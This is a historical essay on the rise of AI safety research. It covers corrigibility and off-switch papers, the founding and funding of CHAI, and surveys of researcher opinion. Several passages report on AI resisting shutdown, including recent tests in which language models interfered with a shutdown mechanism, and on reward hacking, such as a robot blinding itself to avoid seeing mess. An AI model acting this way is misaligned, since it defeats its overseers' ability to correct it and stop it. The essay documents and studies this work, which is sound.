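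Other researchers have tried to get AI systems to defer to people in different ways. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and the original game is a special case with three states. The AI's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned rather than from doubt about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps that doubt and treats shutdown as a kind of assistance game in which the robot may also block or cause a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley, under which an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. It also discusses whether such results show that the problem is catastrophically hard. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the same two conditions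 as the original paper did ten years earlier, that the machine must be properly uncertain and must regard people's interventions as good evidence. No one has shown how to guarantee either condition in a large neural network.

### Safely Interruptible Agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, was presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in June 2016. The paper examines how switching off a robot can affect what it learns. It describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Going out therefore earns the robot only about 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, though nobody intended to teach it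 that.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, as if the robot had chosen to stop, and to keep the interruption from affecting what the robot learns. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if no one ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how good each action *a* is in each state *s*. After each step they adjust an estimate towards a target. For an immediate reward *r* and a next state *s*′, the targets are:

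- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in the next state
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action the agent actually takes next

When the operator stops the warehouse robot in the rain, Q-learning still bases its estimate of the value of being outside on the best action available there, which is carrying the box. That estimate is 1, ignoring the discount, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa's estimate also includes the forced stop, so it falls to about 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also gave a simple fix for Sarsa, which is to update the estimate during an interruption with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

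The proof for Q-learning requires a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action forever. Interruptions that always succeeded could prevent it from exploring enough, so the button must sometimes fail at first and gradually become reliable. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker version of the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. In that proof the button may fail with probability 1/log(*t* + 1) at step *t*, which is still about 7% after a million steps. They offered this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

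MIRI (2016) called the paper a "new angle of attack" on corrigibility. The difficulty is in training a machine that does not learn to avoid its off button. Newspapers missed this when they called the paper Google's big red button, since the button itself is easy to build. But Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has given the robot the correct reward function. Russell worried about machines with the wrong reward function, which a safely interruptible machine would keep pursuing between interruptions. Such a machine also does not prepare for a shutdown, even a scheduled one. Orseau and Armstrong left open the case of a robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night and should tidy up first.

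*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the result to groups of agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned it into a small test, in which an agent crossing a grid can step on a button that disables its off switch. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible without changes. Companies later used methods of this family to train language models, so the guarantee for Q-learning does not apply to those models.

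### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The most influential of the four papers did not go through conference review. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a preprint released in June, listed five research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. One of FLI's grants supported Christiano's work. They illustrated all five problems with an office cleaning robot:

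| Problem | What the robot might do | One idea for research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | Penalise changes to the surroundings |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Plant loopholes that raise an alarm if the robot uses them |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone, because asking about every object takes too long | Learn from a small number of human evaluations |
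| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | Experiment in simulation first |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | Detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help |

Amodei and colleagues trace the first two problems to a wrong objective, the third to a good objective that is impractical to check often, and the last two to failures that occur while a system learns or when its training doesn't match the world. The problem of side effects is a smaller-scale version of Russell's argument about the variables left out of an objective.

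Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that their ideas would solve little. A robot that avoids all change would also try to stop other people from changing things. It is better to compare the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising a robot's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for one bit, because it has only two settings.

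"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoids Bostrom's emphasis on superintelligent agents. It argues that such talk could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that researchers could usually discuss accidents more productively as practical problems in current machine learning. It suggests experiments that a graduate student could start at once, such as having a program learn Atari games while it sees its true score only occasionally. This approach made the subject accessible to people who shared Ng's view that worrying about superintelligence was premature, but the paper mentions the problem of shutdown, the subject of two of the other papers, only briefly under side effects.

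### What practitioners used

The work on scalable oversight had the clearest effect on practice. By December 2016, researchers at Berkeley had an algorithm for learning from occasional rewards (Krakovna, *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, 2016). In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The method trains a network to predict those choices and uses the predictions as the reward. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this and CIRL as two approaches to learning a reward. Companies later used the 2017 method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Concrete Problems* was only one source of this approach, since it cites earlier work on learning rewards from people,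 but two of its authors, Christiano and Amodei, helped develop the 2017 method.

CIRL has remained mostly theoretical. Some of its supporters argue that it is better than training on human feedback, because a machine that learns while it acts can ask questions and remain uncertain. But human feedback is far easier to use with a large neural network, and it doesn't require computing an optimal strategy for a two-player game. Some of the weaknesses of human feedback are ones that Amodei and colleagues had predicted. Garber and colleagues cite work showing that when people see only part of what a system does, training on their feedback can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

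Later work also used the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to organise the subject. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper" and goes through the problems one by one, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) introduces safety with the paper's example of a cleaning robot.

Research on the off switch has moved from proofs to experiments. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that, in recent tests, some leading language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The off-switch game predicts this behaviour for a machine that treats its objective as certain, but such tests do not establish why the models did it.

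## August 2016: a research center at Berkeley

While Russell was working with three Berkeley colleagues on the cooperative game and the off switch, he was raising money for a research center. Jeffrey Norris reported its launch for the university on 29 August, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the announcement, Russell gave the example of a household robot that uses a white dress to clean the bath because it doesn't know that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath. He said AI systems must remain under human control even if they become more capable than people, and that "we need cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions".

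### The founders and the grant

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) had seven founding investigators besides Russell. Abbeel, Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan.

The researchers involved in the center did not all have to share Russell's fears. Selman had said the year before that superintelligence was not a major worry. When Carmichael asked him for the most likely AI doomsday, in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, he named an arms race in autonomous weapons. He added that many researchers thought the risk was manageable, and talked about simultaneous translation and robots that would help old people stay in their homes.

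Open Philanthropy gave the center $5,555,550 over five years, its biggest grant in the field up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. That is more than four-fifths of the total FLI's 37 projects had received. A doctorate takes about five years, so Russell could promise students support until they graduated.

He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, over ten years. He had plans for most of this money, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without much more funding. He estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant provided $1.1 million a year.

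Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the decision, because it was months away and competition was stiff. The application probably failed, since CHAI still relied mainly on donations years later.

Open Philanthropy expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Open Philanthropy's staff were studying how philanthropists had built other academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new centers. That is weak evidence unless unsuccessful efforts included new centers less often.

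The case for backing Russell in particular was stronger. Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on these risks, and it thought he had a good reputation throughout the field. But if he was the only one, the center would depend heavily on him.

In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Russell told Conn (2016) that he hoped to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs and "to start training the researchers who will take this forward".

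### The Leverhulme Centre

Another university center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened at Cambridge in 2016, although Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* lists its founding under 2015. CHAI was part of a computer science laboratory, and its researchers mostly had to satisfy the reviewers of technical conferences. The Leverhulme Centre had more room for philosophers and social scientists, who could study AI without building AI systems.

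In 2020, Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre and Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute criticised the habit of dividing AI research into near-term and long-term. They argued that the division conflates several questions, including how capable the systems are, how far ahead their effects reach, how large those effects are and how certain anyone can be about them. An algorithm that already chooses what people read could affect politics for decades without gaining any new capabilities.

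### How the forecast came out

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and be seen by at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers as having a reasonably good reputation.

CHAI reached its spending target a year late, spending about $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019. Lack of money does not explain the delay, because the center still had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2019. Finding people probably took longer than expected. In 2020 the pandemic reduced spending to $1.65 million, less than a quarter of the $7 million a year that Russell had thought possible.

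CHAI almost certainly met the reputation condition, since one adviser's good opinion was enough. By the summer of 2018, Russell's group had published at three of the field's main conferences.

Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, also says the investigators have a very strong reputation. But Founders Pledge relied on current and former Open Philanthropy staff for its assessment, so it is hardly independent. The recommendation also says CHAI proved that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning produces machines "necessarily deferential to humans". The off-switch result holds only under certain conditions, so it does not support such a strong claim.

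Open Philanthropy's forecast therefore seems to have narrowly failed, and only on spending. This is little evidence about its judgement, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the predicted event happens. By March 2022 Open Philanthropy had assessed 743 of the 1,345 forecasts that were ready for scoring, but it is unclear whether this was one of them.

### Later funding

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a five-year grant that now stands at $11,955,246, more than twice as much per year as the first grant.

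Open Philanthropy also paid for work with CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that could hire people and buy equipment for the center. It gave the nonprofit $705,000, partly for machine learning researchers, and later added $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and someone to look after it part-time. A grant for interns began at $500,000, according to Open Philanthropy, and had risen to $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

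CHAI belonged to a public university, but it depended on a single donor, Open Philanthropy, that was already worried about AI. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given more than $17.1 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds just over $120,000. Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of the money from these three.

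The five-year renewal ended around the beginning of 2026, and CHAI's website was still running at the start of December 2026. The only annual report in the site's menu covers the year to May 2023, so the center's more recent record is harder to judge. Some of the research continued, such as the 2024 paper on off switches that Russell wrote with Garber and others.

### Staff, students and graduates

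In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 other researchers (mostly doctoral students), and a staff of five. According to Timelines, Andrew Critch had been on leave from MIRI, one of the outside institutes, to help launch the center, and became its first research scientist in March 2018.

CHAI kept growing, at least until 2023. It added eight graduate students and eight affiliated faculty between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 (Russell 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*), then two more graduate students, four affiliated faculty and three postdocs over the following year or so (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*). Its annual workshop grew from 30 attendees in 2017 to more than 200 in June 2023. The 2023 workshop met at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel had discussed long-term risk in 2009.

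The three reports name twelve researchers who finished their training and moved on:

| Next post | Researchers |
| --- | --- |
| Professorship | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Karthika Mohan (Oregon State), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Postdoctoral research | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Cornell Tech), Vael Gates (Stanford), Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley) |
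| Technology company | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (DeepMind), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |
| AI safety organisation | Adam Gleave (FAR.ai) |

Fisac spent a year at Waymo before he went to Princeton, and Hadfield-Menell was due to spend a year at Facebook before MIT. Mohan had been a postdoc at CHAI, and the others were doctoral students.

This is an impressive list, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to CHAI. The center is part of Berkeley's main AI laboratory, whose graduates tend to get good jobs anyway. Sadigh belonged to another professor's group and came to CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan.

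Shah's career is better evidence of what the center could do. He switched from programming languages to AI safety, and he joined CHAI in 2017. He also started a weekly newsletter on alignment research, which had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020. Hadfield-Menell was, as far as Russell knew, the first person to get a faculty post at a major university after giving a job talk on the risks of misaligned AI and CHAI's approach to them.

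In 2020 Russell listed "legitimacy building" among CHAI's goals. He meant being open about wanting to reduce AI risk, so that other researchers could more easily publish and apply for grants on the subject. CHAI sent most of its papers to selective mainstream conferences for the same reason. Russell believed this had helped make AI safety respectable, which is plausible, though he was judging his own center.

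### What else counts as evidence

CHAI mainly aims to replace what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which the machine has a fixed objective that everyone assumes is complete and correct. In CHAI's alternative, as in the cooperative games of 2016, the machine is unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Much of the later research is about other kinds of evidence a machine could use to learn what people want.

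One kind is the objective that a designer writes down. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wants, which is probably reliable in the situations the designer had in mind and possibly wrong elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer tests a delivery robot on plain lawns and rewards it for speed. The robot then reaches a flower bed, where cutting across would save time worth 2. If it takes its reward literally, it cuts across. If it sees a 50% chance that trampling flowers does harm worth 20, it expects a net loss of 8 and goes round. This deals with some of the variables that designers leave out, provided the robot realises that a flower bed is something new.

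In 2019 Shah and colleagues showed that a robot can also learn something about people's preferences from the state of their surroundings, without watching them. Suppose it finds an unbroken vase that has stood in the middle of a busy room for two years. If the residents did not care about the vase, they might have had a 10% chance of knocking it over each month, which would give it only about an 8% chance of surviving that long. If they were always careful, it would certainly have survived. A robot that began by thinking both equally likely should now be about 93% sure that they care.

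This helps with the problem of side effects described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Leaving things alone is usually fairly safe because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. The method works less well for things people could not have changed. An intact glacier is little evidence of whether anyone values it, because for most of history nobody could have destroyed it.

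People's preferences can also change. Russell acknowledged in 2020 that the first version of CHAI's model assumes they stay the same, so a machine built on it might alter them freely. The center studied this problem in social media, where algorithms choose what people see to keep them engaged and may change what they want in the process. In 2022 CHAI researchers published a way to estimate and penalise such changes. The center also employed a full-time senior scientist, Jonathan Stray, to work on recommendation systems.

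The reports list many other papers, but the counts are a poor measure of work on controlling advanced AI. Russell counted 54 papers in eighteen months and another 32 in a year. The lists include a study of hepatitis B diagnosis and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a collection of exam questions that AI companies later used to advertise how capable their models were.

### Proofs

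CHAI's researchers did prove theorems. One, by Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell, is about a machine that serves several people who disagree about the facts. Suppose two owners will share a robot tomorrow. One thinks the chance of rain is 90%, and the other thinks it is 10%. An even split would give each owner half of the robot's time. If the robot instead works for the first owner when it rains and for the second when it stays dry, each expects to get 90% of its time. Both prefer that deal today, although one of them will get nothing tomorrow. An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi did not allow for such differences in belief.

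Critch proved another theorem about programs that can inspect each other. Each program will cooperate if it can establish that the other will, which seems circular. He showed that two such programs can still cooperate with limited computing resources. MIRI's researchers had conjectured this but found it hard to write up rigorously enough for peer review. Critch began the proof at MIRI and finished the review process at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. It is a good example of a university center helping to turn an outsiders' idea into an ordinary academic paper.

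These proofs show what idealised agents would do under stated assumptions. They are not the kind Russell had called for at the launch, because they cannot guarantee that a machine someone has built will stay under control. In 2020 Russell conceded Carey's main objection to the off-switch result, that a machine with the wrong initial beliefs may still resist being switched off. He claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem.

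Russell also wrote that a theory of beneficial AI with meaningful guarantees needs a better account of machines as part of the world. The usual mathematics treats a machine as separate from its environment, but events can alter a real computer's calculations, and the computer can tamper with its own sensors. He hoped to work on such an account with MIRI. He considered CHAI to be "in only the first phase" of making its model practical.

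Some of CHAI's best-known results, by contrast, show systems failing. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues found serious weaknesses in programs that had seemed robust in other tests. Russell later reported that CHAI researchers had beaten superhuman Go programs with a silly strategy that no human player would fall for. Such failures are a good reason to want proofs, since they show how little an impressive record guarantees, but they do not help produce one.

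By 2023 the systems that most needed guarantees were large language models. Russell still insisted that it must be possible to prove an AI system will work in both expected and unexpected situations. He also noted that nobody designs these models in the traditional sense and that they work on "unknown principles", which leaves little to base a proof on. In October 2022, six years after its launch and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CHAI brought 51 people to Berkeley to draw up a research agenda for AI systems that engineers could verify.

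## 2017 to 2026: measures of academic standing

CHAI's record shows that one group could publish, teach and place its students. How far the rest of the discipline accepted AI safety depends on whether acceptance is measured by opinion, publications, teaching or academic posts. AI safety has also been adopted outside universities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, cites a preliminary report from a United Nations scientific panel and the second version of a risk management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI. Such adoption is separate from academic standing, because a government can commission a report on a subject that few professors would let a student work on.

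### Russell's argument, put to his peers

The best evidence on opinion comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a Californian group that studies forecasts about AI. She has repeatedly used the same survey to ask machine learning researchers about Russell's argument. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers the first round, sent in May and June 2016 to researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) cover the next two rounds.

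Respondents read an extract from Russell's 2014 comment for Edge. In it he sets aside "spooky emergent consciousness", makes his points about misaligned objectives and self-preservation, and ends his argument about neglected variables with "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents were asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
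| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses to the survey | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so fewer people answered this one (1,322 in 2023) than took the survey. The share choosing one of the top two answers rose from 39% to 58%, then fell to 54%. The share who thought the problem was not real or not important fell from 30% to 14%.

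The published table for 2016 gives the fourth answer as "an important problem", without the "very". If the questionnaire itself changed, later respondents were choosing a more strongly worded answer, so the real rise would be somewhat larger than the table suggests.

The 2022 round closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the change in opinion came before the public boom in AI. The combined share for the top two answers fell by four points between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. That fall could be chance, even if all 738 respondents in 2022 had answered the question, but the drop in the top answer from 21% to 13% is probably real. The 2023 round also covered four more publication venues, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers from the original two conferences held very similar opinions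 to the full sample where this was checked.

The surveys do not show whether opinion moved soon after 2015. The first round took place in the summer of 2016, sixteen months after the open letter, so its results may already include any effect the letter had. The next round was in the summer of 2022. Another team surveyed researchers in 2019, but it reworded many questions, so AI Impacts does not treat most of those results as comparable.

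A rise in the percentages also doesn't mean that many people changed their minds. The 1,634 authors contacted in 2016 were everyone who had published at the two conferences, while the 4,271 contacted in 2022 were a random half, so the pool had grown about fivefold. By 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half had started after the first round. Some of the shift probably comes from newer researchers who encountered Russell's argument early and never came to find it embarrassing.

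### Important, but worth working on?

Respondents also compared the value of working on the problem today with that of working on other problems in AI. Academic legitimacy depends more on this comparison, since a professor can think a problem is important and still advise a student to work on something else.

| Working on it today is | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More or much more valuable | 8% | 27% | 31% |
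| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Less or much less valuable | 63% | 40% | 30% |

In 2016 most of Russell's peers agreed with Andrew Ng, at least that other work should come first. By 2023 they were evenly divided on this, and the largest group thought the problem about as valuable as any other. The share who called it harder than other problems rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in both later rounds.

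Respondents also answered a broader question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with its current effort. The survey defined this as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, with examples that ranged from interpretability to policy. About half of respondents wanted more of it in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Funding and staff grew between the last two surveys, so respondents who wanted "more" in 2023 were asking for a larger total than those who wanted "more" in 2022.

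Researchers became much more willing to call Russell's problem a proper subject for AI, but on the whole they did not come to think disaster more likely. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average rose from 9% to 14%, then fell back to 9%.

### Who answered

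Most people who received the survey did not respond. If all the nonrespondents had rejected Russell's argument, the true share calling the problem very important would have been about 8% in both 2016 and 2023, with no rise. That assumption is extremely pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on nonrespondents resembling respondents.

The organisers were also close to the people whose views they were measuring. The Future of Humanity Institute, FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 round, and its authors included Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, who was then working on an FLI grant.

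In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method, Grace gives good reasons to think that the bias is small. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Those who had thought little about the matter gave the same median risk as everyone else.

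Senior researchers are under-represented in the surveys. In 2016, respondents had an average of 2,740 citations, against 4,528 for a sample of non-respondents. In 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as others to take part. This matters for a claim about the AI establishment, but perhaps not much. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was lower, at 48%, among those with twenty years or more in their field.

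The 5% figure deserves less trust than the answers about Russell's argument, because choosing between "important" and "not important" requires no skill with small probabilities. When newspapers reported the figure in January 2024, Scientific American ran an article objecting to it, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events.

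### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

One large survey from 2025 seems to conflict with all this. When AI researchers were asked which one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. The survey had about 50% more respondents than AI Impacts' own, but AI Impacts criticises it for a response rate of 4% and for selecting its population in a way that outsiders cannot check.

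Even if the 3% is accurate, the two results are compatible. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe may well worry more about something that is already happening. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The 3% is useful evidence against reading the answers about Russell's argument as a sign that AI researchers spend their days worrying about extinction.

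A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Much of the approval is therefore probably approval of a short summary. Researchers often regard neighbouring subfields this way. Few machine learning specialists, for example, could explain the central ideas of computational linguistics.

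The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2022 and 2023 rounds in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The journal's editor-in-chief had signed the open letter. Grace had also run a round in 2024, and wrote that autumn that its results were coming soon. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

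### Papers

The number of safety papers depends heavily on what counts as one. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. The corpus omits preprints and the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences, which were not yet available.

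To find the relevant papers, they drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics from surveys of each subject. They then had a language model check every paper that contained at least one keyword. This left 6,442 papers:

| Keywords in the paper | Papers | Share of all 102,329 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Both | 609 | 0.6% |

By this count, about one paper in 36 was purely about safety. The definition covers robustness and distributional shift as well as alignment and existential risk, so a paper about image classifiers that fail in fog could qualify. The share about losing control of advanced AI must be much smaller.

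Still, the total comes to nearly 500 safety papers a year. FLI's list of publications by its grantees had 43 entries by the end of 2016, and 33 more papers followed in 2017. These figures are not strictly comparable, because other people were also publishing on safety and FLI counted work that Roytburg and Miller might exclude. But the gap is too wide for definitions to fully explain. Publication started on a small scale soon after 2015, and most of the growth came later.

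### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller focused on who works with whom. They trace safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, through the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and ethics research to scholars who study bias, accountability and the effects of deployed systems on particular groups. Some people on the ethics side argue that work on long-term risk draws money and talent away from harms already happening. Some on the safety side complain that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on.

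Roytburg and Miller found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. Chance would produce a figure nearer 50%, and the difference held up in their statistical checks. Only 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within a camp to 90.7%.

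The split may be less complete than this suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% were classed as mixed because their work contained keywords from both sides. The published shares of same-side collaborations are 73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers and 83.1% overall. These figures fit together exactly if every collaboration is within one side or between the two, so the calculation either omits the mixed authors or assigns them to a side.

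The divide, whatever its size, affects how well publication figures measure standing. A subject can have thousands of papers at good conferences while many of the people who study the harms of AI think it has the wrong priorities.

### Doubts about the research itself

Acceptance also depends on whether outsiders think the work is sound. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, calls alignment a leading strand of safety research but says it rests on the "contested belief" that aligning systems with human values can prevent them from escaping control. It also argues that the field has not properly examined what human values are or whose should count. Russell and colleagues admitted in 2015 that they had no formal definition of "beneficial".

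Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment needs stricter evidence than other AI research because it tries to show that something will never happen. A standard statistical rule, not taken from his paper, shows how hard this is. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a billion, the target that aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures per flight-hour, would take about three billion tests without a failure. These limits hold only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy.

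In a pilot study he coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and he coded it alone. He calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He argues that alignment research needs to be better, but the pilot doesn't show that it is worse than neighbouring fields, because he did not code a matching set of ordinary machine learning papers.

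### Conferences and the textbook

The 2016 workshop that Dietterich and two MIRI researchers helped to organise was followed by many others. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) reported that workshops and panels on safety had become a regular fixture at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. They still called AI safety a "nascent research community", despite endorsements from Russell and Bostrom, and noted that it had no independent conference. Thomas Krendl Gilbert was himself at CHAI, so the assessment was not hostile.

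Research on fairness in machine learning is a good comparison because it also grew out of a workshop at ICML. According to Dean and colleagues, it had its own conference from 2017. Safety research took longer, but by 2026 the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was holding an annual conference with a substantial community of technical safety researchers, who share it with ethicists, lawyers and philosophers.

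The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2020, drops the standard model that earlier editions taught and that CHAI wants to replace. Russell and Norvig state this in the preface and first chapter. The chapters on decision-making cover machines that are uncertain about human preferences, including the off-switch problem and assistance games. The philosophy chapter now has "safety" in its title.

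A student who skips that chapter will therefore still meet Russell's argument, which was not true of the third edition. The book is limited as evidence about the discipline, though, because Russell wrote it. It shows what lecturers around the world were willing to assign, and most of them presumably chose it for its chapters on search and probability. The change came five years after the open letter and two years before ChatGPT.

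### Courses and posts

Courses specifically on AI safety began soon after 2015. FLI's grants had supported five by the end of 2016, and Russell ran a graduate seminar at Berkeley. Permanent posts took longer because students first had to finish their doctorates. Progress reports dated 2020 to 2023 list the five professorships that CHAI's researchers won, including Hadfield-Menell's at MIT.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) is a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through the new association's conference. About 71% worked in academia. Respondents had spent an average of 4.4 years in the field, so a typical one started around 2021 or 2022. Someone who entered the field just after the open letter would have had about eleven years' experience, more than two standard deviations above the average.

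This result could reflect steady growth in the field rather than a rush into it after ChatGPT. If the number of newcomers doubled every three years and nobody ever left, average experience would also be about 4.4 years. The sample is small and includes many people from law, policy and philosophy. Only 32 of the 93 gave a technical subject as their main area.

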